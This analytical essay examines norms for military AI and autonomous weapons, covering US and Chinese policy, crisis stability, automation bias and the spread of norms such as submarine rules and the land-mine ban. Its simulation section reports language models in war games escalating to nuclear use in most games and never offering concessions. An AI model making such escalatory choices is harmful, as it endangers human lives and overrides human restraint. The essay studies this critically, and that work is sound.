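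International forums have no agreed definition of the lethal autonomous weapons that governments are trying to regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same confusion about definitions in Washington.

### What the United States says and does

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. Officials and commentators often cite an American rule that a human must stay "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each use of force, but an article in War on the Rocks points out that no such rule exists.

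Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must give some of these weapons an extra review before development and another before use, but supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these extra reviews. Garamone (2023) adds in the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, so a person is responsible for the result even when the weapon selected the target.

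The directive covers weapons better than it covers the software behind them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not set out how to use or test AI, although American forces have recently used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. An officer who approves a hundred targets picked by a program may have decided very little, yet the weapon may not count as autonomous under the directive.

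American policy has moved towards faster adoption. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let lower-ranking officers buy and test small drones. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, though commanders remain accountable. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

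The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. This requirement, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, removes a supplier's refusal as a possible check and leaves more of the oversight to the chain of command. Trump justified the hurry partly by claiming that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the memorandum contains no evidence for this.

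In the same document Trump rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum contains no such prohibition, though Trump also ordered a classified annex. The omission does not mean that Washington now allows machines to launch nuclear weapons, since Congress made it American policy in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. But a Chinese analyst who compared the two presidents' documents would still find that Trump's public text lacks an explicit safeguard that Biden's contained.

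Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon aims for it to begin operating by October 2027, according to a November 30 memo reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Some members of Congress, by contrast, want tighter rules. A 2026 U.S. Senate draft would require the Pentagon to set levels of human judgment for autonomous weapons and the AI that supports them. It would also require operators to keep a way to switch off a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the House version as less detailed and final passage as uncertain.

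### What China says and does

China's public position sounds stricter. In a 2022 working paper for a United Nations arms conference, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would restrict China very little, because hardly any army wants a weapon it cannot switch off. The looser navy's gun in the strait would be acceptable, since an officer can interrupt it.

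China has not published rules comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know much less about who must approve which decisions. It displayed armed robots and large combat drones at its military parade in September 2025, but outsiders cannot tell from the display how much commanders will let them decide. Because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, it might refuse to let a machine make a decision that it would not trust a colonel to make, or it might prefer the machine because a machine cannot defect.

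Xi and Biden have both promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said so in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. These pledges cover the decision to use the weapons, but not software that judges whether an attack is under way or drafts the options for a president. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States does not. But the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land. The United States has long kept that option, so in either country the person making the decision might have only minutes.

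On this evidence, neither state is clearly stricter. The United States has published more detailed checks but is now revising them to move faster, while China has made broader promises that outsiders cannot easily test. Planners in either country should therefore prepare for a rival whose norms could be looser or stricter than their own.

### Tempo in battle

Suppose a missile skims the sea towards a ship at one kilometre per second, and the ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, which gives the crew 30 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to identify the missile and the interceptor needs 15 to reach it at a safe distance, an officer has 10 seconds to approve the launch. A navy that requires this approval, and whose officers need 20 seconds to give it, will lose ships that a navy with looser rules would save.

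A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that weapons such as hypersonic missiles arrive too fast for a human to be in the loop. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons reflects the same problem. Even a fairly strict state will therefore probably automate its last line of defence.

Removing human approval often saves little time. If a strike takes an hour, including planning, moving the aircraft, flying to the target and five minutes for approval, removing the approval saves about 8 percent of the time. A blockade or an invasion takes weeks to prepare, so saving a few minutes on approval would matter little. Looser norms help most when the human decision is the slowest step, and armies can often speed up that step without removing it, for instance by approving a type of target within a set area in advance.

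An enemy can also exploit a quick trigger. The first navy could send cheap decoys towards the looser rival, which would waste its interceptors on them and reveal the positions of its radars. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead to an "unintended engagement", or force against something the operators did not mean to hit.

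If the rival instead becomes stricter, the first navy gains time and a new target, the rival's radio link, because an officer at headquarters can approve a shot only if the radio works. Jamming has cut the link between many drones and their pilots in Ukraine, which is one reason engineers there have given drones software to finish the attack alone. A strict state must protect its communications or have a fallback rule for when they fail, and an enemy will want to know what that rule is. In the strait, the first navy might be safer from a strict rival on an ordinary day but in more danger after jamming that rival's radios.

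### Stability in a crisis

Suppose a collision in the strait kills sailors on both sides, and each government suspects the other of planning something worse. Under the first navy's rules, an officer would have time to radio the other ship after a warning shot. If both navies used the looser rules, the first shot could draw return fire within seconds, and the two governments would learn of the battle only after it had begun.

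Pauses have mattered in nuclear crises too. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The software had worked as designed, but its design did not include this common-sense check.

Automation could also give leaders more time. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to launch early. If it knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, it could wait to see whether a warning of attack was real. This is the best argument for the Soviet "dead hand" system, which by most accounts still left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American equivalent in War on the Rocks.

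The argument works only if the system never mistakes an earthquake or a power failure for an attack, and if the rival believes the system works. It also assumes that a worried state would choose this kind of automation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could also push a state to adopt launch on warning, which leaves less time to think. The leader's capability may therefore cause the lagging state to speed up its decisions, which would in turn endanger the leader.

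A rival with stricter rules for automated decisions would usually be less dangerous in a crisis. But if those rules require every nuclear decision to pass through one leader and one communications network, an attacker has fewer things to disable. A leader who knew this might decide to launch sooner.

### Crisis simulations with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers based loosely on the early Cold War. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved.

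At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. In two of those cases, the simulation's random accidents had pushed GPT-5.2's choice further up the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It rarely used them in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. A defence ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

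Payne's rules account for some of this aggression. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side with enough territory won, so restraint was usually a losing strategy. In some scenarios, Payne also told the players that the opportunity might not come again. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. The study also included only a small number of games, and developers have since released newer models.

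The results of the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues are less alarming. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of their answers about escalation, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

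The two results are closer than they look. Payne's average game had about sixteen turns and two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. That would explain about half of the 95 percent rate in Payne's games. The rest probably comes from the rules of the game and from facing an opponent who retaliates.

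Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether generals would answer more consistently. The prompts were all in English, and Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

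Earlier studies found similar instability. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated suddenly, in rare cases to nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game simulating a US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models on 400 scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* and found that they often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark a year later, the average rate of nuclear options was lowest for the United States, at 10 percent, and highest for North Korea, at 31 percent. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so planners should not treat either pattern as permanent.

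These experiments measure models, not the norms of any state. They matter to the thought experiment because the looser navy acts on whatever answer its model gives, while the first navy lets an officer reject the answer. The value of that review depends on the officer.

### Accidents that cross borders

Suppose each navy's software assesses 10,000 ships a year and wrongly labels one in a thousand, or ten ships, as attackers. The rival with looser rules may fire on all ten unless its supervising officers interrupt in time. If officers in the first navy catch eight of the ten mistakes, that navy fires on two innocent ships.

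But people tend to defer to automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Officers who deferred at that rate would let through six or seven of the ten mistakes, so the first navy would in practice follow much looser norms than its rulebook sets.

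Unlike students in a laboratory, naval officers train for years and know that lives are at stake. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger group on a more military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training helps, but that an officer with only a little might do worse than one with none. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, under no threat.

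Real accidents support the same conclusion. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. A Pentagon review found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. Britain was an ally and shared in the investigation. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival during a crisis, its government might have responded without waiting for an investigation.

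Human control has also led to disasters. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A navy with looser rules on automated decisions and very accurate software could therefore cause fewer accidents than a stricter navy with frightened officers. But the software would have to be accurate in the confusion of a real confrontation, with an enemy trying to fool the sensors, and neither navy can gather much evidence of that in peacetime.

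The victim also has to work out whether the attack was an accident. In Payne's simulation, only the side that had the accident knew about it, and the opponent saw only the more aggressive act. The looser navy would likewise struggle to be believed whenever its software fired by mistake. It could blame the machine, but so would a government that had attacked on purpose. If a named captain must answer for every shot, the other side at least has somebody to question and may see the captain punished.

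A strict rival would probably have fewer accidents of this kind. The first navy would then have more reason to treat any shot as deliberate, which would make the rare accident more dangerous.

### Predictability in bargaining

A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Suppose a government values holding its position at 10 and suffering a nuclear strike at minus 1,000. It should back down only if it thinks standing firm carries more than about a 1 percent chance of a strike. A rival leader's threat will therefore fail if the government puts the risk at 0.1 percent. But if the rival convincingly hands the decision to a machine, then even with no change in either side's arsenal, the government may raise its estimate to 2 percent and back down.

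Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on British members of Parliament and the British public. They described a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in which Moscow threatened nuclear war, and varied whether a person or an automated system would carry out the threat. The public found automated threats more credible. However, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the second of two studies of the public, the automated threat was not significantly more effective than the one a person would carry out. Explicit threats, especially automated ones, also had drawbacks for the state making them.

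Respondents could assume that the system was automated. A real government would have to wonder whether its rival had kept a hidden off switch, as any sensible rival would want to. If both sides handed over their decisions, neither could back down after the other had failed to. In Payne's games, when one side took nuclear action, up to and including actual use, its opponent de-escalated on the next move only 25 percent of the time.

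Automation makes a rival predictable only when the machine follows a rule that others know, as a simple tripwire might. A language model that gives different answers to the same question does not meet this condition, and its owner may be no better than an enemy at predicting its answers.

A strict rival is easier to predict, and its opponents can exploit that. GPT-5.2 lost every one of Payne's open-ended games, even though its side had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, because the other models learned that it would hold back. Payne concludes that capability brings no strategic benefit without the willingness to use it. His scoring rules exaggerate the point, since real states have reasons to stop besides fear of the other side's next move. Even so, if captains in the first navy learned that their rival's headquarters never approved a shot, they could move a little further across the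 strait each month.

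## Whether the leading state's norms spread to others

Suppose five more states patrol the disputed strait, and the navy with the best AI lets its software fire without an officer's approval. If the other five copy it, the cautious first navy faces six navies that are quick to fire instead of one. If the five agree to keep requiring an officer's approval, the leader is the only one without that rule and has to explain itself after every accident.

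Many people claim that whoever leads in AI will write the rules for everyone. CNAS's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) argues more carefully that the United States has a chance to shape how armed forces use AI for decades, but that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely ignored military norms. So even people who want America to write the rules don't expect its technology alone to spread them.

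A norm can spread on paper, when other states sign the leader's text, or in practice, when their officers start to behave as the leader's officers do. Neighbouring states' safety depends mostly on practice, which can differ from what a government has signed. A government might sign a declaration on human control and still let its software fire without human approval, or it might refuse to sign anything and quietly copy the leader's training manual.

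### How a norm catches on

Political scientists usually start from the "life cycle" of norms that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) applies it to military AI. A norm emerges when campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, campaigned for the protection of medics and the wounded after seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough governments join, the norm "cascades", and others adopt it to look respectable, even with little pressure at home. Eventually people stop arguing about it.

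A norm rarely begins to spread rapidly before about a third of all states have accepted it. Women's suffrage took about 80 years to reach 20 states, around 1930, and then reached 48 more in the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed one in Ottawa that December. Which states join also matters. France and Britain both made land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country that had none. The norm spread even though the United States refused to sign.

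The one-third figure comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has a good theory to explain it. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps explain why tipping points are so hard to predict. Suppose ten states are deciding whether to require an officer's approval for every shot. The first will require it whatever the others do, the second will if at least one other state does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. The first state's decision brings in the second, then the third, until all ten have the rule. But if the second state waits for two others instead of one, the first state adopts the rule and no other state follows.

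That failed cascade could succeed if the first state were the leader and other governments counted its choice as three. The next three states would then join immediately, and the rest would follow. But a cascade can also start without the leading state. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States did.

### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

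*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes four ways one government's policy can change another's. The paper is about the spread of free markets and democracy, but the same mechanisms can be applied to norms for automated decisions.

Coercion includes threats, conditions on loans or supplies, and softer pressure, such as setting a standard that weaker states find hard to ignore. A state can coerce others more effectively if it leads in supplying AI. An American company could make human approval of strikes a condition of using its models. Anthropic tried something similar in its dispute with the Pentagon, which blacklisted Anthropic and struck a deal with OpenAI on the same day, as Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A foreign army would have even more alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models,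 which no supplier can cut off.

The leading state must also want to use its leverage to spread its norms. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) observes that Washington now defines "American AI" by the chips and models it runs on, and no longer asks buyers for substantive commitments about how they will use it. The administration expects this to preserve American leverage, but a buyer could run American models on American chips and still let the models choose targets without supervision.

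A leading state can put pressure on others without intending to. Simmons and colleagues cite Mexico, which had little choice but to open its economy once the United States and Canada had formed a free-trade area. Similarly, a state that automates its missile launches leaves its neighbours less time to decide how to respond, whether or not it wants them to automate too.

Competition spreads a policy when states fear losing out to a rival that has adopted it. After the United States reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, the countries that followed most closely had similar market economies and competed with it for investment. Armies might loosen their rules for the same reason if waiting for an officer's approval loses battles. But Simmons and colleagues expect competition to spread policies more between equals than from the strong to the weak. If so, the leader's norms should spread more when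 its lead in AI is narrow, because only a close rival can hope to catch up by copying. A state that is far behind might still automate out of desperation.

The competitive model also assumes that governments can see each other's policies almost perfectly. Tax rates are public, but a navy's firing procedures usually aren't. Navies may therefore set their rules in response to what they imagine their rivals do, and if each imagines that the other is reckless, both could loosen their rules before either has evidence of the other's recklessness.

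Learning means changing one's beliefs after seeing how a policy worked elsewhere. Leading states attract attention, so more governments learn from their successes, but those successes are poor evidence about their norms because better technology may explain them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that dropping the requirement for officers' approval helps to win wars, and then sees a state that dropped it win one. If the winner's technology gave it an 80 percent chance of winning without any help from the looser rule, and a 90 percent chance with it, the government should raise its estimate only to 53 percent. If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, so that the winner's chance was 50 percent without help from the rule and 90 percent with it, the estimate should rise to 64 percent.

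Governments probably don't make this correction. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, in research introduced by Simmons and colleagues, found that countries were strongly influenced by evidence that shrinking the public sector helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that it didn't. Generals who already believe in automation could be similarly selective in what they learn from an American or Chinese victory.

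Through emulation, governments copy states they admire or regard as peers, even without evidence that what they copy works. A lead in AI brings prestige, but governments may copy the leader's norms only superficially. Many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but spending then rose only in developed countries. Sweijs and Romansky call this "norm signalling", in which a state adheres to a norm for the sake of its reputation but carries on as before. Governments may also associate the prestige with the leader's weapons rather than the limits on them. A small navy that wants to look modern is more likely to buy the leader's drones than to copy its approval procedures.

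### How receiving states change a norm

Amitav Acharya thinks that accounts of this kind treat the receiving state as too passive. *How Ideas Spread* (2004) argues that local leaders borrow the parts of a foreign idea that fit their beliefs, discard the rest, and use the result to strengthen existing institutions. In Thai shrines, for instance, Buddhist deities stood beside the local spirits instead of replacing them.

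Acharya's main case is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which considered two foreign ideas in the 1990s. "Cooperative security", which came from Cold War Europe, led the association to hold formal security talks among its members and to anchor a wider forum for the Asia-Pacific. This idea fitted the association's habits of consultation and gave it a larger role. The other idea, letting members involve themselves in one another's internal problems, clashed with the founding principle of non-interference and produced only weak policy instruments. Acharya expects foreign ideas to be reshaped in this way where local norms are strong, respected insiders promote the new idea, and part of it can be grafted onto an old one.

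Human control of weapons meets all of these conditions, since every army already believes that officers should command. That makes the norm easy to accept and easy to reinterpret. The Pentagon can satisfy its own version by having a commander decide when to switch a weapon on. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang, China's delegate to a 2026 summit on military AI, spoke of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and of weapons that always remain under human control. In a Party-run army, that might mean control by headquarters. Even if both governments signed the same statement, the first navy still wouldn't know who could stop the other ship's gun.

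Researchers have better evidence about surveillance than about weapons, because governments buy cameras and facial recognition more openly. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of the world's advanced democracies used such systems, so buying them doesn't by itself make a country resemble China.

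Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other states to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such bias in imports of American AI. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but may not have caused it, since a government facing unrest may both buy surveillance technology and crack down. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that technology transfers from the Chinese company Huawei increased digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies.

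This fits Acharya's argument better than the idea that a tool spreads its maker's politics. Exports make it easier for a government to do what it already wanted. A lead in supplying AI probably affects norms on automated force most in armies that were already inclined to remove officers from decisions to use force but lacked the software.

### Norms that come from using weapons

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, focuses more on engineers, instructors and operators than on campaigners and treaties. Bode and Huelss (2018) made an early case in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms can arise from practice. Bode (2023) argues in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that designing, training for and operating weapons with autonomous features have already shaped what states regard as human control.

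Air defence is the clearest example of how norms can form through use. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode explains that the operator must approve or reject a target presented by the system, sometimes with as little as ten seconds to decide. That is hardly enough time to check the target independently. The time limit follows from the speed of missiles and the design of the machine, not from a decision at any conference, and armies that use such systems every day can come to see a ten-second approval as normal. Practice also came before formal rules with land mines, which armies used for decades before diplomats wrote a convention about them.

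If Bode is right, a lead in adoption matters more than a lead in model capability. The army that first uses a system in large numbers decides what the system's screens show and how instructors teach officers to respond. Allies that buy the system inherit those choices. The leading state could then shape other states' conduct without proposing any rules, and might do so even while its diplomats defend rules stricter than its own practice.

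But a common practice is a norm only if people think it proper. One test is whether governments feel they have to justify violating it. When the United States explained why it needed land mines in South Korea, it implicitly acknowledged the norm against them. Governments reveal so little about military AI that outsiders can seldom apply this test. Bode's team has to infer practices from manufacturers' brochures, similar civilian products and informal conversations. Secrecy also limits the spread of practices, because rivals can't copy procedures they haven't seen.

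Sherman's dissertation, *Fighting in the Future Tense* (2022), attributes the strongest military power's development of autonomous weapons, despite growing objections, to a conflict between the norms of global governance institutions and those in the security cultures of defence establishments. An American diplomat and an American weapons engineer may therefore be following different norms, and foreign officers who train with American forces will mostly encounter the norms the engineer follows.

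### Submarines and merchant ships

In February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. The United States protested that the attacks were unlawful, and Germany held back for a time. Germany resumed them in full in February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April partly because of them. After the war the United States helped turn its objection into law. A treaty signed in London in 1930, and a 1936 protocol repeating its terms, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. By 1939 nearly fifty states, including Germany and Japan, had accepted this rule, enough to count as a norm cascade by the one-third measure.

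In September 1941 President Roosevelt called German submarine attacks in the Atlantic piracy. On December 7, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the US Navy to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". The historian Joel Ira Holwitt has shown that naval officers had been discussing and planning such a campaign for months before the attack. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

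Competition and learning explain the American turn to unrestricted submarine warfare better than coercion or admiration, since nobody forced the United States into it and nobody there admired Germany's example. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its main advantage, and a ship with one gun might sink it. The submarine also had no room for the crew it was supposed to rescue. American officers knew how close Germany had come to starving Britain in 1917, and Japan was also an island country that depended on imports.

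The practice therefore spread from Germany, which had the weaker surface fleet and lost the First World War, to the richest country in the world. Britain, which had the largest navy for most of this period and the most to fear from submarines, wanted to abolish them altogether but couldn't enforce even the milder rule.

The breach also weakened later attempts to enforce the rule. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on those violations. One reason was Admiral Chester Nimitz's written statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day of the war there. Yet no government repealed the 1936 protocol, which is still in force. A state that relied on its rivals' signatures to predict how they would use their submarines would have been badly wrong.

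Poison gas is a counterexample. European armies held large stocks of it in the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield, although they had used it heavily in the previous war. They could win battles without gas, and each side expected the other to retaliate with it. Following the submarine rule put navies at a much greater disadvantage because it took away most of what made submarines useful.

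For AI, this suggests that a norm requiring an officer's approval would break down first in missile defence, where waiting for approval can mean losing the ship. It might last much longer for planned air strikes, where approval adds little delay. In 1941 everyone could see that a torpedo had hit a merchant ship, but after an AI-assisted attack the victim may not know whether an officer approved it. A government could therefore abandon its own restraint in response to a violation that never happened.

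### The record on military AI

In 2023 the US State Department tried to lead in setting norms for military AI by launching the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries joined, but China did not. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out.

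A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same year. Its closing documents aren't enforceable either. They mostly contain what Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* calls common-sense commitments, such as using AI in line with the laws of war.

| | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
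| US-led Political Declaration, from 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No |

REAIM twice came close to 64 signatories, a third of the United Nations' 193 members, but in 2026 only 35 of the 85 states taking part signed. The drop seems to give some support to the view that leaders matter, since states seem to have become warier once Washington stepped back. Horowitz and Kahn think governments unsure of their future relations with the United States find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. But the 2026 document was also meant to make general principles more specific, which may have deterred some states from signing regardless of what Washington did.

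Geopolitechs summarises an explanation of the two absences by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. In Jin's account, the United States fears that rules would erode its technological advantage, while China objects that "responsible use" is vague and that the text does nothing to offset early movers' advantage. This account, from a Chinese newspaper, flatters Beijing, but Jin also says that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems, which is much the same motive the article attributes to Washington.

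The United Nations has dealt with a narrower subject, autonomous weapons, for longer. The General Assembly passed a resolution on them by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and another by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for both, and Russia voted against them. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on the subject, but more than 150 states still voted for it. The small loss of support suggests that other states do not simply follow the leader.

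Votes in the General Assembly aren't binding, so campaigners put more hope in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. At its conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which the conference chair, Julien Thöni, described as starting to draft an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They left open whether the accord would be binding.

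About 100 states support this norm, well over a third of the world's total, so by numbers alone it should already be cascading. But it lacks the states that matter most to its purpose. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that states with the technology are reluctant. China's position is less clear. It proposed a ban, but a narrow one from the start, and Bode told Ruigrok that Beijing has since sought more room to develop such weapons itself.

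The convention works by consensus, so any single member can stop an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A state therefore doesn't need to lead in AI to block these talks. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, which is far behind the leaders in AI models.

### Rules from states that do not lead

China has offered itself as an alternative to the United States in setting AI norms. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, with more than 140. Neither resolution covers military uses, and both required little of their supporters, so the number of co-sponsors is a better measure of goodwill than of influence. In 2025 Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation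 Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Werbach expects Chinese influence in international bodies to grow as Washington dismisses them, but adds that the bodies may come to matter less.

Britain, which trails the United States and China in AI, wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain can't proceed without them the way the A Coruña signatories did. The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

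Middle powers have run the REAIM summits from the start. The Netherlands launched them, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second, and Spain hosted the third. Acharya argues in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* that weaker states make rules to protect themselves from domination or neglect by stronger ones, which may explain such efforts. Horowitz and Kahn advise the middle powers to continue regardless of how much the great powers take part, and to use the summits to help one another adopt military AI safely. This help could change practice among 35 armies even if it never restrains the two strongest.

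A government with a large market can also spread its rules without leading in technology. The European Union leads in neither chips nor models, but foreign companies often apply its privacy law worldwide because they want European customers and prefer to run one system. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It will affect the navies in the strait less, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Civilian rules might still affect armies indirectly if they adapt products that already meet those rules. Bode is interested in whether China's strict regulation of civilian AI will reach its army in this way.

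The land-mine treaty shows how much states can achieve without the leading powers. In 1996, states agreed to only modest limits on mines under the consensus-based convention through which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they had a treaty within fourteen months, without the United States, Russia or China. The United States kept its mines but hardly used them for decades, until it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. States that agree to keep officers in charge of their weapons would probably face similar pressure to leave their agreement if a hostile neighbour with better AI stayed outside it.

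## Relative gains: when a rival's benefit counts as one's own loss

States sometimes turn down a deal that would leave both sides better off. Realists, scholars who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security, expect this to happen often. Kenneth Waltz explained why in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from one another, so a state must worry about how its partner will use its gains. It therefore asks "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If a rival takes two-thirds of the benefit, it can spend the difference on weapons.

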